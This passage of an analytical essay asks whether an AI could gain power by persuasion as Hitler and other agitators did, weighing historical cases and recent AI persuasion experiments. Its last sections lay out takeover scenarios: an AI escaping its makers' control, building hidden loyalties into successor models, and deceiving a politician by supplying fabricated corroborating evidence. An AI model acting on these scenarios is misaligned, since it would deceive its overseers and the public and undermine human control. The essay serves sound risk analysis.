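Scott Alexander ranks Muhammad above Hitler as a persuader, and this comparison is stronger than those with Napoleon or Stalin because Muhammad had no troops and no office when he began to preach. Historians have to be cautious about the details, since believers wrote the earliest surviving biography more than a century after his death, but the outline is fairly widely accepted.

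Muhammad gained followers slowly in Mecca. He began preaching in public around 613, and nine years later only about seventy followers moved with him to Medina, although others had already taken refuge in Abyssinia. W. Montgomery Watt, whose *Muhammad at Mecca* (1953) and *Muhammad at Medina* (1956) were long the standard academic accounts, emphasises that Muhammad could preach only because his clan protected him. That protection weakened when his uncle Abu Talib, the head of the clan, died in about 619. Muhammad sought support in the nearby town of Ta'if, but its people drove him away.

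Medina was different because its clans had been fighting for years and no one among them could settle the quarrel, so a neutral outsider with religious authority was useful to them. In 622 about 75 people from Medina pledged to protect Muhammad, and an agreement that most historians regard as authentic made him the arbiter of the clans' disputes. Over the next ten years he led raids on Meccan caravans, fought several battles, married into important families and made treaties with nomadic tribes. *The Early Islamic Conquests* (Fred Donner, 1981) describes how Muhammad combined a new religious message with these older methods of building power, including gifts to former enemies. Mecca surrendered in 630, almost without a fight, to an army that tradition puts at 10,000.

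Muhammad therefore gained his first foothold mainly through persuasion, so among these rulers he best supports the argument's second premise. Watt credits him with gifts as a visionary, a statesman and an administrator, but only the first has much to do with preaching. His audience also mattered a great deal. He had preached in Mecca for years with modest results before Medina, a town with a particular problem, invited him in. Medina had no government, army or police that could have stopped him once its clans agreed.

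### Mosley's audiences and votes

Oswald Mosley began with far more advantages than Hitler. He was heir to a baronetcy, entered parliament at 22, became a minister in the Labour government of 1929 and had a reputation as one of the best speakers in Britain. In 1930 he resigned because the government rejected his plan to reduce unemployment, and the next year he started the New Party. According to Spartacus Educational's *British Union of Fascists*, the party's candidates got 36,377 votes in the general election of October 1931, less than 0.2% of the national total, and Mosley came last in Stoke. The left-wing writers Conze and Wilkinson (1935) blamed the defeat on the labour movement's bitter hostility to anyone who broke away from it.

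Mosley then visited Mussolini and in October 1932 founded the British Union of Fascists (BUF). *Another Nationalism*, a study of the party in south Wales, gives the best available estimates of its membership.

| Date | BUF members |
|---|---|
| Mid-1934 | 50,000 |
| Late 1935 | 5,000 |
| Late 1936 | 15,000 |
| Outbreak of war, 1939 | 22,500 |

The peak came while Lord Rothermere was supporting the party in his newspaper, the *Daily Mail*, which ran the headline "Hurrah for the Blackshirts!" He withdrew his support in July 1934, and over the next year and a half the party lost nine tenths of its members. The historian Philip Williamson, in *The Conservative Party, Fascism and Anti-Fascism 1918-1939*, calls the surge a newspaper bubble. He notes that another press baron, Lord Beaverbrook, had recently attracted about 200,000 members to a campaign for tariffs within the empire. Two other events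 also contributed to the party's fall. In June Mosley's stewards had beaten hecklers at a huge rally in the Olympia hall in London, and at the end of that month Hitler's murder of the SA leaders gave many British people a clearer idea of fascism.

Some 11,000 people came to hear Mosley at Earls Court in July 1939, but his party never won a seat in parliament. It was strongest in the East End of London, where it polled almost 8,000 votes in the 1937 local elections but won no seats.

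### Coughlin's thirty million listeners

Father Charles Coughlin had a much bigger audience. In 1926 he was the priest of a new parish near Detroit with twenty-five Catholic families, and a local radio station gave him free time to raise money. After the Depression began, he talked mostly about bankers, communists and the economy. In January 1931 CBS asked him to drop some controversial material, and he spent the broadcast attacking the network for trying to censor him. By one estimate, listeners sent 1.25 million protests. CBS eased him off the air that spring anyway, so he built his own network by buying time from individual stations.

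By the mid-1930s, about 30 million people listened to Father Charles Coughlin every week, according to Tianyi Wang's *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (2021). The Social Security Administration's *Father Charles E. Coughlin* puts his peak audience at a third of the nation. He received more than 10,000 letters a day, more than the president did.

Coughlin had supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 but turned against him, and in 1936 he helped found the Union Party to defeat him. The party's presidential candidate was William Lemke, a congressman from North Dakota. Coughlin promised to stop broadcasting if Lemke got fewer than nine million votes. Lemke got 892,000, under 2% of the total, or about one vote for every 34 people in Coughlin's weekly audience.

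The historian Charles Tull concludes in *Father Coughlin and the New Deal* (1965) that "attracting vast audiences is a far different matter from attracting votes". Lemke was a dull speaker whom few people outside the Midwest had heard of. The party was not on the ballot in every state, had few local candidates and had no jobs to hand out. Coughlin admitted that only about a tenth of the members of his organisation, the National Union for Social Justice, had stayed loyal. He thought the rest trusted Roosevelt more to look after their material needs.

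Tull takes the result as proof of how little influence Coughlin had, but Wang's evidence suggests otherwise. Wang compared counties that should have had similar radio reception if hills hadn't blocked Coughlin's signal to some of them. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, Roosevelt's vote share was about 2.4 percentage points lower. In the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), an interview about the research, Wang said that Coughlin persuaded about 28% of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt. Studies of news media typically find persuasion rates between 6% and 20%.

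These findings are compatible because most of the votes that Roosevelt lost went to the Republicans. Wang estimates that the smaller parties, including Coughlin's own, gained only 0.4 points, and the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Coughlin could take votes from Roosevelt, who still won 46 of the 48 states, but he could not transfer his listeners' loyalty to a new party.

Coughlin also depended on other people to reach his audience. In 1939 the broadcasters' association adopted a code that kept controversial speakers out of paid programmes, and by 1940 almost no station would sell him airtime. In 1942 the government barred his newspaper from the post, and his superiors in the Church told him to choose between politics and the priesthood. He went back to his parish and stayed out of public life.

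### What was different in Britain and America

The slump was milder in Britain than in Germany, and recovery began in 1933. That probably hurt Mosley, but it cannot explain Coughlin's failure, since the American slump was as deep as Germany's. Coughlin's obstacle was a popular president who was visibly trying to relieve the slump.

Williamson argues that the Conservative Party was a bigger barrier to fascism in Britain than the anti-fascist groups of the left. It had the support of most of the right and much of the centre, so people who feared socialism already had a strong party to vote for. In Italy, such voters had come to think that the traditional parties could not protect them, and they moved to the Fascists. Williamson finds that only a handful of the more than 450 Conservative members of parliament in 1934 had any meaningful connection with the British Union of Fascists. He also objects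 to treating the economy as an independent force that saved Britain from fascism, since governments chose the policies that affected it.

Mosley and Coughlin faced governments that could rule without their support. The British government had more than 550 supporters in parliament after the 1931 election, and Roosevelt won 61% of the vote in 1936. Giolitti and the German conservatives courted agitators because they lacked reliable majorities. Britain also restrained its fascists by banning political uniforms in 1936, whereas Italian army depots had supplied the Fascist squads.

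Some writers give more weight to the fascists' own failings. Malik (2020), in *The Failure of British Fascism*, discusses Graham Macklin's biographies of six British fascist leaders and mentions their "sheer incompetence" and constant infighting. That may be true, but incompetence is easy to find in people who lost. Hitler's party had plenty of infighting too, and his first coup attempt landed him in prison. Malik also describes mainstream politicians taking up the fascists' issues, as Margaret Thatcher did in 1978 when she talked about immigration to win voters from the National Front. A speaker who finds a popular grievance may therefore help a bigger party that adopts it.

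### Selection on the outcome

Lists of obscure men who became dictators include only the successes, so they don't show how often men with the same qualities failed. This error is called selection on the outcome.

Suppose that 1,000 gifted agitators appear over a century, 100 in collapsing states and 900 in stable ones, and that 3 of them reach power, all in collapsing states. Someone who reads only the lives of these three will notice that they all spoke brilliantly and lived through a collapse, but cannot tell how much either fact mattered. Including the agitators who failed shows that the success rate was 3% in collapsing states and zero in stable ones. If collapse made no difference, the chance that all three successes would fall among the 100 people in collapsing states would be about one in a thousand. Collapse therefore helped a great deal, but it was far from enough, since 97 of the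 100 failed.

We can't tell from these numbers what skill adds, because all 1,000 people have it. We would also need to know how agitators without that skill did in the same collapsing states. Suppose there were 10,000 of them.

| Ordinary agitators who reached power | Their success rate | Success rate of the gifted | What skill adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | A hundredfold better chance |
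| 300 of 10,000 | 3% | 3% | Nothing |

The lives of the three gifted rulers would be the same in both cases, and we can't tell from them what would happen to a speaker much better than any of the thousand.

Nobody has figures to put in the table. Mosley and Coughlin can't supply them, because they are famous failures, and choosing them is also selection on the outcome. Most agitators who failed had no newspaper or radio network behind them, and historians have forgotten them. De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke avoided this problem in their study of interwar elections by including countries whether or not the far right did well there, but they measured economies and votes rather than how well anyone spoke.

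### Luck and ambition

Defenders of the argument can reply that even three cases in a thousand show that gaining power by persuasion alone is possible, and that long odds matter less to an agitator who can make many attempts at once.

They also reply that dictators owed their rise to more than luck. Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before they could carry them out, and few people set out so openly to take over a country. If that kind of ambition is much more common among dictators than among the public, it presumably helped them. For example, if 1% of people and 90% of dictators had it (these numbers are invented), someone with that ambition would be about 890 times as likely to become a dictator as someone without it.

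That is a good argument against pure luck, but it overstates the effect of ambition. People who do not want to rule seldom try, so most of those who failed were ambitious too. Mosley, for example, published his own programme, *The Greater Britain*, when he launched the BUF. The more useful comparison is therefore between ambitious people who succeeded and those who did not. Biographers also look harder for early signs of ambition in a man who later became a dictator than in one who ran a small party.

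Ambition probably helped most by keeping people going until their chance came. Lenin had a party and a plan when the tsar fell, and a less determined exile might have given up by then. Mosley kept going too, and was still campaigning in May 1940, when the government interned him and some 740 of his followers.

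## Can a machine be more persuasive than the best human speakers?

The third premise of the argument is that an AI could persuade at least as well as the dictators did. For years people argued about this mostly by analogy, because there was little to measure. Researchers have now run large experiments, and AI systems have persuaded people better than even world champion debaters in written conversation. The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from supplying a lot of information very quickly, which is different from how Hitler won over audiences in beer halls.

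### The dispute about a ceiling

Nostalgebraist and Alexander disagreed about whether anything could be far more persuasive than the best human cult leaders, but neither had a way to measure how far persuasion could go beyond what the best humans achieve.

How far a machine can surpass the best humans varies a great deal between skills. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so the best machine can only draw. In chess a few players beat everyone else, and machines beat those players. Some sceptics think persuasion leaves fairly little room for improvement because audiences are unpredictable and people resist when they notice someone trying to persuade them. They point out that salespeople succeed largely by finding the right customers and making many attempts, and that famous politicians usually rose only once, so we don't know whether they could have done it somewhere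 else. Others reply that this may be true of speeches to a crowd, where everyone hears the same words, but that an AI could study each listener and choose its arguments to suit them.

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "Words don't work that way." He is probably right, and his example is a good reply to anyone who thinks a few words could control a person. It is a much weaker reply to the idea that an AI could win people over through a long campaign. No dictator needed the kind of power Caplan describes. Hitler asked people to vote for him, pay party dues and march, and he had more than thirteen years to ask before he became chancellor.

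Maciej Cegłowski made a related point in a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). As summarized in Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), he observes that Stephen Hawking, though brilliant, could not talk a cat into a carrier. Intelligence does not compel anybody to do anything. However, a cat, like Alexander's lions, doesn't understand English. The example does carry over in one respect, because a person using a laptop can walk away just as the cat can.

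Others argue that evolution should already have made both the best speakers and the ordinary listener's defences quite good, because humans who persuaded well have long gained allies, while those who believed everything they heard lost out. This fits Mercier's view that people are less gullible than we suppose. But our ancestors evolved among other humans, who knew roughly as much as they did, talked at roughly the same speed and got tired, so they never had to argue with anything that could produce three hundred relevant words in under a second.

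### Five levels

People who expect superpersuasion, an ability to change minds and behaviour well beyond that of the most persuasive humans, can have very different things in mind. In April 2026 one contributor to the debate proposed a ladder with five levels:

1. Below human: the AI can explain a well-supported idea, but persuades less well than a friend or a decent salesman.
2. Ordinary human: it persuades as well as someone close to you who really wants something, or the best salesman at the local car dealership.
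3. Charismatic leader: it can get some people to devote their lives to a cause, as Hitler and Rasputin did.
4. Hypnotic: it has much stronger effects than any human, either because it tailors its appeal to huge numbers of people at once or because it can get individuals to do things they would never normally do.
5. Complete control: with the right words or sounds, it can make a person do anything the human body is capable of.

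The ladder's author would be surprised if anything beyond mass tailoring, the first kind of level 4, were possible. Caplan's ten words belong at or near level 5. The argument from dictators requires only level 3, an AI that persuades as well as they did.

But charisma depends heavily on the situation, so level 3 may not describe a skill at all. Carl Jung saw Hitler as a mouthpiece for what many Germans already felt, which suggests that someone else might have filled the same role. Rasputin had great influence over the last tsar and his wife, who believed that he could heal their haemophiliac son, but other Russians were unimpressed, and some of them murdered him. If this is right, someone who made a thousand copies of Hitler could not expect each of them to find a following.

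It also makes level 3 very hard to test. Hitler might have done no better than a good debater if he had been talking to a paid volunteer about rail fares in a calm country.

Even at level 2, much of what we call persuasion is exchange. A car salesman can offer a test drive, an employer can offer a salary, and a friend will be hurt if you refuse. An AI that starts with nothing has none of these. It can offer useful advice, though, and people who come to rely on that advice may listen to it about other things.

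### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled humans, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a randomly assigned partner, and rated it again. The partner was either a human or an AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

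Besides a sample of the public, the researchers recruited three groups of skilled persuaders. The first was the top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The second was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and earned more per conversation the closer they came to the AI's results, with a £1,000 prize for the best of them. The third was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

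| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about half as many factual claims again. Yet their effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance. (The last two leads in the table come from slightly different calculations. If one compares the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, its lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1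 after.)

The AI did especially well with people who disagreed. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Some of those who switched may have moved only from mild opposition to mild support. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that persuaders can do little more than rally people who already agree, at least on policy questions that are central to few people's lives.

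No individual human beat the AI either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. The best persuader, a coached debater, had an effect of 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. They estimated a less than one in a thousand chance that another recruit from any of these groups would do better than the AI. This is strong evidence about good persuaders but weaker evidence about a Hitler, since speakers like him are presumably much rarer than one in a thousand.

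In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some talked to one of 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, and others talked to the AI. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The canvassers presumably do most of their work face to face, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the canvassers or the AI.

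### What happened when the AI had to type slowly

In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI replied with 294 words in less than a second. To test how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about 55 words and delayed each one by about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead.

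The AI's advantage depended on how much it could write in the time available, most likely because writing more let it fit in more facts, or things that looked like facts. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and at human speed about 12. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. People who talked to the slower AI rated its arguments much weaker and said they had learned much less, but thought it seemed more human.

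The number of claims is probably only part of the explanation. Judging by the figures for their improvement, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and still only tied with them, which suggests that each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more. Humans may also be able to narrow the gap somewhat outside the laboratory. The platform did not let them paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, but a political campaign could give its volunteers prepared answers.

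This result partly supports both sides of the dispute about a ceiling on persuasion. At human speed, the AI was no better than a very good human, much as nostalgebraist might have expected. But the best human result was evidently not the limit, at least for this kind of conversation. No human can write 294 relevant words in a second, and Alexander never claimed that a superior persuader would need deeper insight into people.

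### A written conversation and a rally

Hitler did almost the opposite of what worked for the AI. In *Mein Kampf* he advised propagandists to stick to a few points and repeat them until everyone had understood. He had time for more, since a two-hour speech has room for several hundred claims, but he seems to have thought that extra claims would get in the way.

A rally, unlike a private conversation, also lets people see how many others agree with them. Everyone in the hall can hear the cheering, so a man who came with a private grudge goes home knowing that two thousand others share it, and that they also know it is shared. This matters a great deal if he is deciding whether to join a march, because it would be foolish to march without thousands of others. An AI could tell him that thousands agree with him, but he would have to take its word for it.

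An AI can also answer each person's doubts, in as many conversations at once as its computers can run, whereas Hitler could not stop a speech to answer one listener. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with two AI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Even so, persuading a million people separately would not necessarily unite them.

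There is very little evidence about AI that speaks aloud. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes a small test in which 24 people talked with an AI by voice while reading a transcript. The AI changed their opinions more than a neutral conversation would have, but the sample is too small to compare voice with text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on human persuasion which found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, so a voice and a face may matter less than admirers of great orators think. But they also warn that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the people they tested, and an AI seeking power would have to compete with such people.

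### Bigger models, more facts and more errors

In a 2025 *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes an AI persuasive. They collected 76,977 responses from British adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The effects in this table are again points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on persuasiveness |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 |
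| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of the same size | +3.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 |

The small effect of personal information weakens the theory that an AI would win by studying each listener. No method of tailoring that the researchers tried added more than one point. Telling the model to appeal to people's moral values made it less persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. These models had only a little information about each person, such as their age, their politics and a short explanation of their opinion, so a system that had read years of someone's messages might do better.

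Model size also affects persuasiveness less than Alexander's argument suggests. If the trend held, a model trained with a thousand times more computing power would move people about five points more. Among models that companies had already refined in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable effect of size. The newer models in the 2026 experiments moved people by about 13 points, compared with 11.8 points for the better version of GPT-4o a year earlier, although the two studies used different issues and instructions. More intelligent models may eventually persuade people in ways that these conversations did not reveal, but so far persuasiveness has grown slowly compared with other abilities.

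Training a model to persuade can do more. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change a person's mind most, and the first model then sent that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anybody could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. They estimate that an AI with every advantage they studied would move the average person 16 points and would move someone who initially disagreed 26 points.

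A highly persuasive machine would also make a lot of false claims. Fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims overall as more true than false. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims met that standard, compared with 78% under other instructions. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said that a model that runs out of good evidence "has to start grasping at straws". The false claims seem to be a by-product rather than the reason the model persuades people, since telling one model to make things up made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

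Listeners are poor at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, people were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of its claims were false. That would help a dishonest persuader, at least until someone better informed joined the conversation.

### Voters and their candidates

Opinions about rail fares or planning law may be easier to change than loyalty to a politician. In a study that *Nature* published in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI models could change people's support for real candidates in three countries. In the United States, 2,306 people took part before the 2024 presidential election. According to Polskie Radio, probable Trump voters who talked to a model supporting Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and probable Harris voters who talked to a model supporting Trump moved 2.3 points towards him.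 These effects are about four times those of video advertisements in earlier American elections. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that the shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points.

Few of the American participants changed their minds about how to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. They mostly felt a little warmer towards the candidate they opposed. A ten-point shift would matter more in a country where many voters were undecided. The difference between the countries suggests that persuasion depends on how settled people's loyalties are, and most Americans had had years to make up their minds about Trump. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding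 the AI's purpose.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the two 2025 studies, reports that about a third of the effect on voters remained a month later. The study of British political issues found 36% to 42% remaining after the same interval. A longer follow-up found less lasting effects. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people who had talked with an AI or a human between five and ten months earlier. The effect of a single conversation with the AI, the best persuader anyone has tested, had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The Hamburg marches had a smaller initial effect, but it was still present more than 300 days later.

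### Getting people to act

A would-be ruler needs people to act, and changing their opinions may not make them act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter a name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Face-to-face canvassers have often had smaller effects in other studies.

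The instructions and models that changed opinions most were different from those that got the most signatures. Of eight methods, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign, though it still worked. The best method for getting signatures let the AI choose among several approaches, including getting people to make a definite plan and asking for small commitments before larger ones.

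The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not support the cause, but it got signatures mostly from people who already did. Getting those signatures is much closer to what the Nazis did in 1932, when they mobilised people who had shared many of their views for years. An AI could therefore gain an active following without being especially good at converting opponents, if enough sympathisers already existed.

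### Conditions that the experiments left out

Almost everyone in these experiments was paid to take part. In ordinary life people can ignore a message, and most have little interest in discussing politics with a machine for fifteen minutes. The researchers repeatedly call this a serious obstacle, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to listen may matter more than what the AI tells them. Hitler had the same problem in 1919, and the army solved it by ordering soldiers to attend his talks.

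The AI in these studies also talked to each listener without competition, but in an election rivals would reply. A voter who talked first to a model supporting Harris and then to one supporting Trump might end up roughly where she started, but the studies didn't test this. Rivals could also accuse any AI that became influential of political bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they perceived it as politically biased.

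An informal contest in 2025 gives some idea of how rivalry affects persuasion. A newsletter writer for Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, promised to try hard to settle a bet as "no" and invited users to talk him out of it within a month. Users who had bet on "yes" tried threats, flattery and cat pictures, and the harder they pushed, the harder those who had bet on "no" pushed back. He gave in at the end, after users had promised about $4,000 to charity and one especially persistent man had befriended him. The contest involved only one person and a trivial decision, but the winning side needed money and a meeting in person as well as words, and an AI would have to find a way to obtain both.

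Lasting loyalty is harder to study than a change of opinion. The evidence is mixed on whether repeated contact makes an AI more or less persuasive. Jack Clark's *Import AI 414* describes a 2025 experiment in which 1,242 Americans took a quiz while a human or an AI tried to steer their answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than the paid humans, whether arguing for right or wrong answers, but its influence weakened as the quiz went on.

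Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people could still trust an AI with a very bad record. Participants answered a set of reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. When they learned the correct answer after each discussion, they followed the AI's advice 67% of the time if it had been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time. In another experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

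Politics rarely provides such quick feedback. A voter may wait years to find out whether a promised policy works, and may never learn whether the other party's would have worked better. An AI that gives bad political advice could therefore keep people's trust for some time. But Jones and colleagues asked physics and probability questions, chosen because people were unsure of the answers. Accepting an adviser's help with a puzzle is very different from following that adviser through defeats and scandals, as Hitler's core supporters did after 1923. Some people do become attached to chatbots over months of conversation, but these experiments were too short to capture that.

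The experiments also tested only actions that required little sacrifice or risk, such as giving away part of a £1 bonus or signing a petition. The men who joined the SA risked injury, prison and sometimes death. Ethical rules rightly stop researchers from testing whether an AI could persuade people to take such risks. Because the participants acted alone, the studies didn't test whether an AI could get thousands of people to gather in the same square at the same time and stay there when the police arrived.

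### How far the third premise holds

The third premise is well supported for changing a stranger's opinion about policy in a written conversation. AI systems did this better than every group of humans they were tested against, even when the humans were offered large prizes, given weeks to prepare and coached. There is also good evidence that AI systems can get sympathetic people to take small political actions. These results are evidence against the view that the best humans are already at the limit of persuasion.

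But the AI moved people only about 40% further than the coached debaters did, and most of the effect had gone within a year. That is better than human, but it isn't superpersuasion, and it is far below the upper rungs of the ladder. We don't know whether an AI could match Hitler's greatest skill, turning people who came to hear him speak into a devoted movement, or whether it could have handled Papen and Hindenburg. I think it is more likely than not that future systems could match good human politicians at most of this, since nothing in the experiments points to a barrier, but this is a guess because nobody has tested these skills.

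An AI would not need to be a genius to match the effect of Hitler's speeches, because his visits added very little to the local Nazi vote. But speeches that achieved so little by themselves would not bring an AI much closer to power.

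## Could an AI find or create the conditions that dictators needed?

Besides skill as a speaker, an agitator in interwar Germany or Italy needed a crisis, elite sponsors, armed followers and institutions to capture. The fourth premise is that an AI could find or create all of these conditions. Its defenders usually imagine the AI acting through a human proxy, and they don't think it would have to be much more persuasive than the best humans. They think it could wait for a crisis, or that AI might cause one. They also suggest that the heads of AI companies could act as sponsors, and that the AI could back many proxies at once.

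### A crisis

Defenders say an AI could spend years failing, as Lenin did before the First World War gave him his chance. It would not grow old, lose heart or have to earn a living in the meantime.

However, AI models do not last long at present. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that OpenAI's GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days. It was the default model for 451 of them, longer than any other since the original ChatGPT. Hitler needed more than thirteen years to become chancellor. To last that long, an AI would have to escape its makers' control or pass its goals on to its successors. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, describes a similar scenario in which each generation of AI systems builds a hidden loyalty into the next. A company's chief executive starts the process in that scenario,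 but a misaligned AI might also attempt it.

The AI might not have to wait for a crisis if AI itself caused one. Defenders expect the technology to strain societies about as badly as the events of the early twentieth century did, most likely through mass unemployment. But a crisis helps some politicians more than others. The failure of Danatbank won votes for the Nazis because they already had somebody to blame for it. If AI put millions of people out of work, they would probably blame AI, and an AI that openly asked for their support would face the same problem as a banker running for office in Germany in 1932. Fortune reported in April 2026 that hostility to AI was rising and starting to turn violent (Nolan 2026). An AI that hid behind a proxy would have less trouble, because the proxy could campaign against AI.

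Defenders also say that a determined group can destabilise a stable society, and that much of Lenin's writing is advice on how to do it. But Lenin did not start the war that brought down the tsar, and Hitler did not cause the Depression. Mosley tried for most of a decade to turn British discontent into a crisis of the state and failed. The government must also be too weak to deal with the crisis, and Coughlin failed partly because Roosevelt's was not. An AI with enough time could probably find a country with both a crisis and a weak government, but it would have little control over where or when.

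### Sponsors

Defenders most often name the heads of AI companies as sponsors. They tend to expect AI to turn out well, and most people are fond of things they helped to make. A chief executive who trusted an AI too much could give it computing power and access to hundreds of millions of users without asking voters. Forethought also lists company leaders, heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to stage a coup with AI.

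Politicians could be sponsors too. In one imagined case, an AI tells a busy politician that a long-serving adviser is secretly undermining him. The AI has usually been right before, and when he ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, his state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now his chief of staff has noticed the adviser missing work, a think tank has published graphs that make the adviser look foolish, and angry constituents are writing in. He does not realise that much of this evidence comes from the same AI. The AI succeeds without a great speech because it has given good advice for a long time, and because checking a claim against several sources doesn't help if one system supplied them all.

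Critics reply that politicians have always had expert advisers with their own agendas. Military advisers may exaggerate threats, for example, and democracies have survived this. That is a good reason to doubt that one deceptive adviser would be a disaster, but it is less reassuring if the same adviser serves most of the government and also summarises what its members read.

The analogy with Hitler's sponsors is limited because an AI would attract sponsors for a different reason. Schleicher and Papen courted Hitler because he had millions of voters and they had hardly any. A company or a general would want an AI for its work, so the AI would not need followers or eloquence to attract them. Forethought suggests that if people staged a coup with secretly misaligned AI systems, the coup might succeed for a while before the systems took power for themselves. This resembles the German conservatives'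 mistake in January 1933, but it is closer to Harari's story of the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries. Forethought adds that people would be less likely to use an AI that was obviously misaligned.

A sponsor also has more control over an AI than Papen had over Hitler, because he can test it, retrain it or switch it off. But Hindenburg had the legal power to dismiss Hitler and never used it, so this control only helps if the sponsor wants to stop the AI in time. If he doesn't, other people might have to stop him. The employees who got Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave could presumably also threaten to leave if a chief executive were taking orders from an AI.

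### Followers of a chatbot

People have already campaigned for an AI model without any sign that it asked them to. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users objected that the company restored it within days. OpenAI (2026) said some paying customers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. In the same statement, on 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

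Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, about ten per account, published in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts got about 58 million views, an average of fewer than a thousand each. The number of accounts is almost twice the membership of Hitler's party in August 1921, but posting a hashtag takes much less commitment than paying dues and going to meetings.

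PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that some users were planning street protests against GPT-4o's retirement at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and in other cities, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described people trying to build a replacement at home. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset". OpenAI retired the model on schedule. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026) reported that users then wrote about AI friends being "erased".

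OpenAI said only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. If that is a share of all ChatGPT users, it understates the model's popularity, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers. Even so, the protesters were a small minority, and they won only when the company lost little by giving in.

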